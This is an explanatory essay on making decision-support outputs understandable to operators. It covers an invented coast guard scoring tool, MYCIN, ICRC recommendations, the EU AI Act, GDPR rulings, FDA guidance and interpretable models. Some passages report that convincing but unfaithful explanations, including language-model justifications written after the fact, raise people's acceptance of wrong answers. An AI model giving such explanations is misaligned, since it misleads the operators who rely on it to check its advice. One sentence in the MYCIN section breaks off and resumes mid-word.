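# Explaining the outputs of decision-support systems to the people who use them

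## What an operator needs to know about a machine's recommendation

A decision-support system is software that takes in data and gives a person an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals, benefits offices, airlines and armed forces all use such software. The person who acts on the output is responsible for the result, and must judge in each case, often within minutes, whether to follow advice given as a number or a line of text. An explanation is whatever the system or its makers supply to help with that judgment.

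The operator is the person who uses the system's output to decide or act. Developers build the system. The decision usually affects other people, such as patients or claimants, who may never see the screen. The model is the part of the software that turns inputs (data) into an output (the result). Developers can write a model by hand as a list of rules, or a computer can learn one from past cases.

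Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. Its inputs were laboratory findings about a bacterium, such as its shape and how it took a stain. The model was a large set of rules from medical experts, the output was a list of probable organisms with suggested drugs, and the operator was the physician who ordered the treatment. In a benefits office, a program might compare the income a claimant declares with payroll records and mark the claims that look like overpayments. The operator there is the caseworker, who either stops the payment or calls first to check. In the military, some states have computerized the estimate of how many civilians an attack would incidentally harm, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. The inputs would include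 the weapon and the number of people nearby, and the output is the estimate. The operator is the commander, who treats the estimate as one source among several in judging whether the attack would be proportionate.

### A tool with two inputs

Real systems are mostly too big to work through by hand, so it helps to have an invented one that isn't. A coast guard has a program, the ship tool, that advises an officer which vessels to inspect. It has two inputs. G is 1 if the ship's transponder (the radio device that broadcasts its position) went silent, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if a database flags the ship's owner, and 0 otherwise. The model is one line:

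score = 10 + 20G + 10F + 40GF

The tool advises inspection from 50 points. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four cases:

| Transponder silent (G) | Owner flagged (F) | Sum | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 10 | none |
| no | yes | 10 + 10 | 20 | none |
| yes | no | 10 + 20 | 30 | none |
| yes | yes | 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 | 80 | inspect |

Neither finding alone gets a ship inspected. The last term in the formula multiplies G by F, so it adds its 40 points only when both are 1. The reasoning behind such a design is sensible, since a silent transponder on an ordinary ship is probably broken, while one on a suspect owner's ship is worth checking.

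### What the Red Cross committee asks for

The annex to the ICRC's submission contains sixteen preliminary recommendations on AI decision-support systems, written with the use of force in armed conflict in mind. Under Recommendation 2, developers should design interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming the user, and "allow users to challenge the output". To make this possible, the ICRC wants users to understand "the causal link between inputs and outputs", how the algorithmic processes work, and "the weighting given to and the currency of underlying datasets". A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim needs to understand the same things. Each is a separate requirement, because an operator can understand any one without the others.

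Suppose an officer sees a ship with a score of 80. The causal link between the facts and the score is how the score would change if the facts were different. If the transponder had stayed on, the same ship would score 20 and the tool would no longer give its advice. The officer could learn this by running trial cases through the tool, without seeing the formula.

The process is how the tool gets from its inputs to its output, and trial cases don't fully reveal it. The formula is most of the process here, but the tool first has to set G, using rules for how many hours of silence turn it into 1 and what to do if the coast guard's own receiver was down that night. An officer who knows exactly how the score responds to G may still not know whether a receiver fault counts as a silent ship. Conversely, someone can have all the code and numbers of a large learned model and still not know how a particular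 input affected the output in a particular case.

Weighting is how much each source affects the output. The ship tool uses two sources, the transponder record and the ownership database. The ship that scores 80 gets half of its points from the term that needs both, so the formula's 20 points for the transponder and 10 for ownership are at best an incomplete measure of each source's weight. For a model trained on data, weighting can also mean how heavily the developers counted each collection of past cases during training. The ICRC's wording seems broad enough to cover both senses, and an operator could not work out the training weights from any number of trials.

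An operator also needs to know how old the data is. The formula returns 80 whether somebody entered the owner's flag this morning or three years ago, before the ship changed hands. An officer who fully understood the causal link, the process and the weights would still miss this, because the formula doesn't include the date.

An officer who knows that the flag is out of date can challenge the output only with some way to correct the flag, get a new score and record the disagreement. An officer who has an override button but lacks the information has no grounds for using it. Even before the 2025 annex, the ICRC wanted users to be able to both understand and challenge outputs. It said so in observations published in 2024 with a commissioned study, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, and suggested designs that let users check an output against another source. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC,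 and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, made the same case in August 2024, arguing that machine learning makes wrong outputs harder for people to spot.

Recommendation 2 has two problems. Its aims conflict, because every weight and date on the screen adds to the load that the ICRC wants to keep down. The ship tool fits on an index card, but a system that fuses satellite images with phone signals does not, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. More seriously, the ICRC concedes in the same submission that complex forms of AI can make it difficult, "or even impossible", for a user to understand how and why an output came from an input. Read strictly, recommendation 2 would therefore rule out some systems. Its wording (developers "should" design so as to "maximize" transparency) favors a looser reading, in which developers are only asked to do what they can. But under recommendation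 9, armed forces should first ask whether to use such a tool for the task at all, so a system could still be ruled out.

In the annex, the ICRC also recommends measures beyond the interface itself. Users should be trained in how the system generates its outputs and where it is weak, and should have access to a record of what testing left out, for instance if developers tried the system only in simulation. They should compare its output with all other reasonably available information, and armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down at some points to leave time for thought. Throughout, the ICRC is concerned about over-reliance, the habit of accepting wrong outputs.

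These recommendations are not binding, though legal duties to explain may apply in a given field. In June 2026, states met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they reached no consensus on how to respond, with ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information.

### One output, or the whole model

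The officer on duty who wants to know why a ship got 80 needs an explanation of that one output, which researchers call a local explanation. The official who decides whether the coast guard should adopt the tool needs a global explanation, which describes how the whole model scores ships. The table of four cases is a complete global explanation of the ship tool, but a table for a tool with thirty yes-or-no inputs would need more than a billion rows.

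Developers tend to explain the outputs of larger models one at a time, and an operator who sees many of these explanations can still misunderstand the model as a whole. For example, silence raises a ship's score from 10 to 30 if its owner is unflagged, but from 20 to 80 if its owner is flagged. An officer who had seen a hundred correct explanations, all for ships with unflagged owners, would think silence adds 20 points and would underestimate its effect by 40 points on the first ship with a flagged owner.

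MYCIN could answer both kinds of question by showing its rules. The rules were built from 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which MYCIN prompted the physician to say whether a patient had caught an infection in the hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient had caught it outside the hospital, there was strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the higher goal of identifying the organism. HOW showed where a fact had come from. When the physician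 asked how MYCIN knew about the oxygen, it cited another rule, and for the stain it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. A physician could also ask about the whole model, such as how MYCIN decides that an organism might be streptococcus, and get back the relevant rules.

The explanation feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and how the group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The chapter also explains that physicians have to understand the basis for a program's advice because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it.

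Showing the rule has its own limit, which Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into when he tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program. One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print that rule. It could not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put the reason in. Some of its behavior had no medical reason at all: it tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. WHY gave an accurate account of what the program was doing and no help in deciding whether the rule was a good one. An experienced physician can fill that in. A student can't, and I'd guess

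ing is no substitute.

A learned model usually has no comparable rules to print, because nobody wrote any. In training, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit past cases. In the ICRC's example, a system may identify a missile by how closely an object matches the things labeled "missile" in its training data. A WHY command could print the model's numbers as a complete record of the calculation, but they would be useless to an operator because no single number stands for "gram-negative" or "transponder silent". In neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, even the individual units are hard to interpret. A 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series from Anthropic's interpretability team, described how these networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. Some learned models, such as short decision trees, are small enough to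 read. For the others, a separate method has to construct the explanation from outside, and that explanation may not match how the model works.

### Faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced the output. It is convincing, or "plausible" in the research literature, if people find it believable. Suppose the coast guard adds a text generator to the ship tool, and it prints "unusual route for this cargo" beside a score of 80. Officers find this believable because they know smugglers take odd routes, but the ship tool has no input for the route. An officer who confirms that the route is odd and sends out a boat has checked something that played no part in the score, and has not examined the three-year-old flag.

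Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are legal. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the reasons given with it for the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot test whether explanations are faithful by reading and rating them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

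An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An operator might reasonably want that system anyway, but the highlights would only signal how far to trust the answer. They wouldn't help the operator work out which input to challenge.

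*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output. Such an explanation is very useful to an operator. If the screen shows that the 80 came from a silent transponder and an owner's flag, an officer who knows the ship has been sold can see the mistake at once.

An explanation can make a machine's answer more convincing without reflecting how the machine reached it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates a language model's answers to hard exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57 percent of them as correct, while those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 66 percent. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, without access to how the first model arrived at its answers. With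 25 people in each group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation is probably out of reach, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to use indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For the officer, the explanation "silent transponder and flagged owner, together" leaves out every number in the formula, but it names the two records to check and shows that if either one is wrong, there is no case for an inspection.

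## Decide what the interface must explain, and to whom

A request for an "explainable" decision-support system is too vague to build from or test against because it doesn't specify who has to understand the output, what they want to know about it or how long they have. The operator's questions are a good place to start because they are much the same across fields, whether the operator is a physician looking at a suggested drug or a coast guard officer looking at a score of 80.

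| Operator's question | Explanation that answers it | Answer for the ship that scores 80 | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | the inputs that produced it | silent transponder and flagged owner, together | a few seconds |
| Why not another? | a comparison with the output the officer expected | depends on what the officer expected | under a minute |
| What would change it? | a counterfactual: what the output would have been had certain inputs been different | 20 without the silence, 30 without the flag, and no inspection either way | about a minute |
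| How sure is it? | a track record in similar cases | how often boardings at this score found something | seconds to read, but officers need training beforehand to know what it means |
| What data is it based on? | the source and date of each input | the flag is three years old | a minute, or longer if the officer phones the registry |

The times are rough guesses for an officer with about five minutes per ship. A coast guard would have to observe its own officers at work to measure the actual times.

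The answer to "Why not another?" depends on which other output the user has in mind. Suppose a ship scores 80. An officer who remembers the same ship scoring 20 last week wants to know what has changed, and the answer is that its transponder has gone silent. A colleague who saw a different silent ship score 30 that morning wants to know how this one differs, and the answer is the owner's flag. Developers can't write this explanation until they have asked officers what they tend to compare an output with. A medical program with dozens of possible diagnoses may have to let the physician pick the alternative.

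The formula doesn't give the officer the probability of finding contraband. A score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance, although some officers will probably read it that way. The coast guard can estimate the probability only from the results of past boardings, and if it boards only the ships that the tool picks, it will have no results for ships that score 30.

Limited time can also rule out an explanation. If a ship will leave territorial waters in four minutes, the officer has time to read only one line, so any other explanation has to come earlier, in training, or later, in a review.

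### Operators are not the only readers

Developers also read explanations, but they use them to look for faults across thousands of cases. They would want to know that most reports of silent transponders in March came from a single receiver station. An officer looking at one ship needs only a warning that its silence may be due to a receiver fault.

Investigators reviewing a pointless boarding or a missed cargo months later need to know what the officer saw at the time. If a clerk has since deleted the outdated flag, running the ship through the tool again gives a score of 30 and no advice, and the officer seems to have boarded it for no reason. Investigators can avoid this mistake only if the coast guard stored the inputs, the version of the formula and what the screen showed.

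The ship's owner has weeks to read an explanation but no training and no access to the tool. The owner wants to know which facts affected the score and whether they are correct. Some owners are smugglers, and a complete explanation would show a smuggler with a flagged company that leaving the transponder on lowers the score to 20.

A single display for all these people would make the officer's one line hard to find, and the coast guard could not show that display to the owner. It makes more sense to keep one record of each case and build separate displays from it, so that everyone at least gets an account of the same facts.

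### The EU's AI Act

Apart from its bans, the European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services (Annex III), and safety components of products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the act, a provider is whoever develops the system and a deployer is the organization that uses it. Confusingly, the act's "operators" include both. The act refers to the caseworker at the screen only as a person "to whom human oversight is assigned".

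Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The organization using the system therefore has to understand its output, largely through the instructions for use. In these, providers must state how accurate the system is, what could lower its accuracy and how people are to oversee it. They must describe the system's means of explaining an output only "where applicable", and its training data only "when appropriate". A provider whose system has no means of explaining its outputs could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have the general duty to make those outputs interpretable. The act doesn't define how much transparency is enough.

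Article 14 requires providers to deliver the system in a way that enables the person using it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The whole list is qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no test or number for any item. A provider might put a warning about over-reliance on the login screen and argue that users are now aware, whether or not they accept fewer wrong outputs. The article comes closest to requiring a result in its first paragraph, under which people must be able to "effectively" oversee the system.

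Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be one of those listed in Annex III, excluding systems for critical infrastructure. The act doesn't define "main elements". To describe the system's role honestly, a benefits office would need to know whether its caseworker weighed the output against other evidence or simply accepted it, so it would have to record that at the time. BEUC, a European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, an aim that Article 86 doesn't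 mention.

In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postpones Articles 13 and 14 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. It did so partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems that predate these deadlines come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for three years before the tool has to meet Article 14.

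Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so these articles don't bind the armed forces that the ICRC had in mind. A navy using the ship tool to look for spy ships would be exempt, and a coast guard using it to look for smugglers probably would not. However, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The ship tool may also be too simple to count as AI, because the act defines AI as software that infers how to generate its outputs, and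 a person wrote this tool's formula.

### Data protection law and two rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected generally has the right to express a view and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Decision support seems to fall outside these articles because a human makes the decision.

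The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and passes it to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Putting a person between the score and the outcome is therefore not always enough to avoid Article 22. The court set no threshold for "strongly". If caseworkers followed a score in 99 cases out of 100, a claimant would have a good argument that Article 22 applies. The argument is less certain where one office both produces and uses the score, because SCHUFA and the lenders were separate organizations.

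In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

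The CJEU disagreed, deciding that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in concise and plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual might suffice, telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

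The court did not specify which changes to the data a firm must describe. A score built from twenty inputs has many counterfactuals, and a firm could choose ones that are true but useless, such as what would have happened if the customer were ten years older.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, it therefore matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Oddly, this makes the claimant's rights depend on how the caseworker uses the score. If the caseworker follows it almost automatically, the claimant can probably use the GDPR to learn how the score came about. A claimant whose caseworker really weighs the score has to rely on Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

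### Clinicians and pilots

In the United States, explanation helps determine whether medical software needs regulatory oversight. Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal category of medical devices if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that fails any criterion can still go on the market, but as a device under FDA oversight. Software that analyzes a medical scan fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are.

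The FDA is fairly specific about what clinicians should be able to find in the software or its labeling:

- the intended user and patients
- the inputs, with instructions for obtaining them and the quality they need
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, in plain language, so that a clinician can judge whether the data represents their own patients
- in the output itself, relevant facts about this patient and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

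It also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first, with more detail available as needed. It adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the individual patient, such as which criteria in a practice guideline the patient met. This scheme does not cover software that advises patients or caregivers, because such software counts as a device.

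The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its recommendations and people rely more on software when a decision is urgent. A program that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can therefore be exempt from device rules, but one that does so for acute back pain after an injury cannot. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, a question left open since its 2022 guidance. It's unclear, for example, whether a decision to admit an emergency patient is time-critical when the physician has an hour to make it.

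A second gap is that the criterion depends on what the developer intends, and the FDA says only that developers "may need" to run usability tests in some cases. A developer could meet the criterion with an explanation panel that hardly any clinician opens.

Aviation has its own rules, and under the EU's 2026 amendment the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes those on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out explainability objectives in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which guides companies seeking approval for a system. The paper separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from those for developers, certification staff and accident investigators. For operations, the company should work out what needs explaining for each relevant output, in how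 much detail and when, given the urgency of the situation. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. Of all these rules, the agency's guidance comes closest to something a tester could use, although it leaves the company to decide how many seconds a pilot has and what counts as having understood.

### Three requirements for the ship tool

Suppose the coast guard's contract includes the sentence "The ship tool's output shall be transparent and explainable." Any screen could meet that requirement. The requirements below replace it, each with its own reader, question and test. The numbers are invented, and a real coast guard would set them according to the harm done by a wrong boarding or a missed smuggler.

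1. **Officers understand the advice.** After one minute with a ship's screen, a trained officer who did not help build the tool can name the records behind the advice and say whether it would change if one of them were different. To test this, the coast guard shows 20 officers one ship each, half of them ships that score 80 and half ships that score 30. At least 18 officers must get both parts right.
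2. **Old data is visible.** Beside each record, the screen shows its source and the date when somebody last confirmed it, with a warning on any owner's flag that nobody has confirmed for 12 months. Testers load 100 invented ships, ten of them with outdated flags. The warning must appear on those ten and no others.
3. **Investigators can reconstruct a case.** For any advice from the past five years, an investigator can retrieve the inputs, their dates, the version of the formula and the officer's screen within an hour, without the developers' help. Testers draw 20 past cases, including some in which a clerk has since corrected the flag. The stored inputs must reproduce the stored score every time.

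With either kind of ship, the officers' test identifies anyone who wrongly thinks that having the transponder off always adds 20 points. That officer would expect the ship scored at 80 to drop only to 60 if its transponder were on, and would say that the tool would still advise inspection.

Twenty officers is a small sample. If only 70 percent of all officers could pass, a group of 20 would still reach the mark about 4 times in 100, which is tolerable. But if 90 percent could pass, the screen would fail about one time in three, so a developer with a good screen might reasonably ask to test more officers.

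Developers can check the second requirement without involving officers, so they can repeat the check after every software update. Meeting this requirement guarantees only that the warning is there, and a separate test is needed to find out whether officers act on it. Explaining the output to the ship's owner would need another requirement, which the coast guard can't write until it has decided how much to tell someone who may be a smuggler.

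## Choose between a readable model, an explained black box and tested performance

Before anyone can design the officer's screen, the developers have to decide what kind of model will produce the score. A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A black box is a model whose steps a person cannot follow, even with full access to it. Developers who choose a black box can add a second program that explains its outputs, or they can leave the outputs unexplained and rely on tests of how often the model is right.

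With a readable model, the officer reads the same calculation the computer performs, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. A black box with explanations attached keeps any accuracy gained from its complexity and still gives the officer some information about the ship at hand. The argument for testing alone is that an officer mostly needs to know whether to believe the advice, and a measured error rate is more direct evidence of that than a list of reasons. The choice depends on how much accuracy a readable model gives up and how well a test predicts what will happen in use, and researchers disagree about both.

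### Scorecards, trees and sums of curves

A points-based scorecard adds up points for each fact that applies. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes one with five lines that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Release at 40 or older subtracts one point. Each of the other four lines adds one, including release between 18 and 24 and having two or more prior arrests. A total of 0 means a 26.9 percent risk, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, and nothing else on the list, scores 2. A computer chose the lines and points by searching whole numbers from -10 to 10 for the combination that best fitted past cases, with a penalty for every line used.

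A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. The ship tool's advice fits in a tree with two questions. The first is whether the transponder is silent and, if it is, the second is whether the owner is flagged. The tree advises inspection only if both answers are yes. It always gives the same advice as the formula, but it doesn't give the score. To keep a learned tree short, developers can have the computer minimize the share of past cases the tree gets wrong plus a penalty for each branch. With a penalty of 0.01, the computer adds a branch only if that removes at least one error per hundred cases.

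A generalized additive model draws one curve for each input. To score a case, one finds the input's value along the bottom of its curve, reads off the height, does the same for every other input and adds the heights to a fixed starting value:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(-score)). In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its age curve is about -0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 at 85. With a starting value of -2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk, and every other curve at zero, a patient under 50 has a risk of about 8 percent and an 85-year-old about 14 percent.

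A plain sum of curves cannot represent the ship tool, because silence counts for more when the owner is flagged. If the four cases are equally common, the closest sum is 40G + 30F:

| Transponder silent | Owner flagged | Ship tool | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 0 |
| no | yes | 20 | 30 |
| yes | no | 30 | 40 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 70 |

The advice is still right in all four cases. But an officer reading the sum would conclude that silence adds 40 points, when in the ship tool it adds either 20 or 60. Caruana and colleagues handle such cases by adding terms for a few pairs of inputs, each drawn as a colored map. Their final model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

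The same team built a second model, with over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Nobody will study them all, so the team sorts the terms by how much they raise one patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the top four terms are total hospital stays and stays in the past 12, six and three months. Each term is accurate, but all four count the same recent stays, so someone who read them as four separate reasons would be misled.

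### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

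One of the other methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

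The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct for asthma, but could not tell what else needed correcting, such as a similar error about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they only had to change one weight to correct it.

An accuracy test would not have caught the error. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and mostly lived. A model that ranked them as low risk scored well, and correcting it would have lowered its score. The test measured how well the model predicted deaths after the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that treatment. Caruana notes in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that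 the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict how patients fare under their usual care.

The 2015 model, fitted to 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352, also learned the asthma pattern. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got faster or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, Caruana's team believes the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing. The readable model had the highest AUC in the 2015 comparison, 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees (a black box that adds up many small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

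The team could not explain every pattern in the curves. For example, they could not tell whether risk jumps at age 86 because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or because of an accident in the data. They recognized the asthma problem because physicians already knew that asthma is dangerous. Reading the curves might not reveal a false pattern that sounds reasonable to physicians.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

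Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she holds that any explanation simpler than the model will differ from it somewhere. If the explanation and the model match in 90 percent of cases, an officer looking at one ship cannot tell whether it is among the other 10 percent.

Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model could use race to imitate a tool that does not use race.

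Rudin also points to practical problems with COMPAS. It takes more than 130 inputs, and if typists get one in a hundred wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain an error. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, but a judge who can't see the formula may assume it does. She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a computer learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. In Broward County it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This result is weak evidence about how such rules compare with modern learned models, because experts designed COMPAS and it is opaque because its formula is a trade secret.

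Rudin argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes this to noise. If chance plays a large part in who is arrested or who falls ill, no model can predict these outcomes closely, and the extra detail in a complex model mostly fits random variation. Many models then have similar error rates. Simple models can approximate many complex ones, so a large set of good models probably contains a simple one.

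The argument makes it likely that a good simple model exists for a given task, but doesn't prove it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the link between noise and the number of good models as proven in specific cases. The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readable models, because two scorecards might predict smuggling equally well from different evidence, one from silent transponders and the other from the last port of call. Each would show accurately how it produced its scores, but an owner whose boat was boarded under one scorecard might have been left alone under the other, and neither would necessarily reveal much about how smugglers behave.

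Companies have reasons to resist readable models. It's hard to charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy, and some argue that secrecy prevents cheating. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards only changes that people ought to make. This is only partly true of the ship tool. A smuggler could keep the transponder on to stay below 50 points and continue smuggling, but the coast guard would then receive the ship's position.

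### How large the accuracy gap is on tables

Rudin claims that readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes on tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Recent comparisons mostly support this claim, with one substantial exception.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had ever had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 people. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89. Each lost about 0.05 when the researchers removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack and so give the answer away. Among the corrected models, an explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs) reached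 0.8430, and the best black box reached 0.8440. Removing the two inputs changed the AUC about fifty times as much as switching between those two models.

The same study shows that editing a readable model has limits. The researchers found by testing that, at a single cutoff, the readable model detected 89 percent of men's heart attacks but only 75 percent of women's. Deleting every term that involved sex removed only about two-thirds of the difference, because other inputs accounted for the rest. Similarly, if a hospital deletes the asthma term, the model could still pick up some of the same effect through wheezing. Further edits nearly closed the gap between men and women, but so did separate cutoffs for each, which worked equally well for a black box.

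On 24 real datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.9094 for the best black box. The paper's own models are more compact but trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 across its full set of 40 datasets. Additive models without pairwise interactions do worse. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) offers a richer model that still uses one-dimensional curves but lets an input's curve depend on other conditions. This model typically closed only about a third of the gap between plain additive models and boosted trees.

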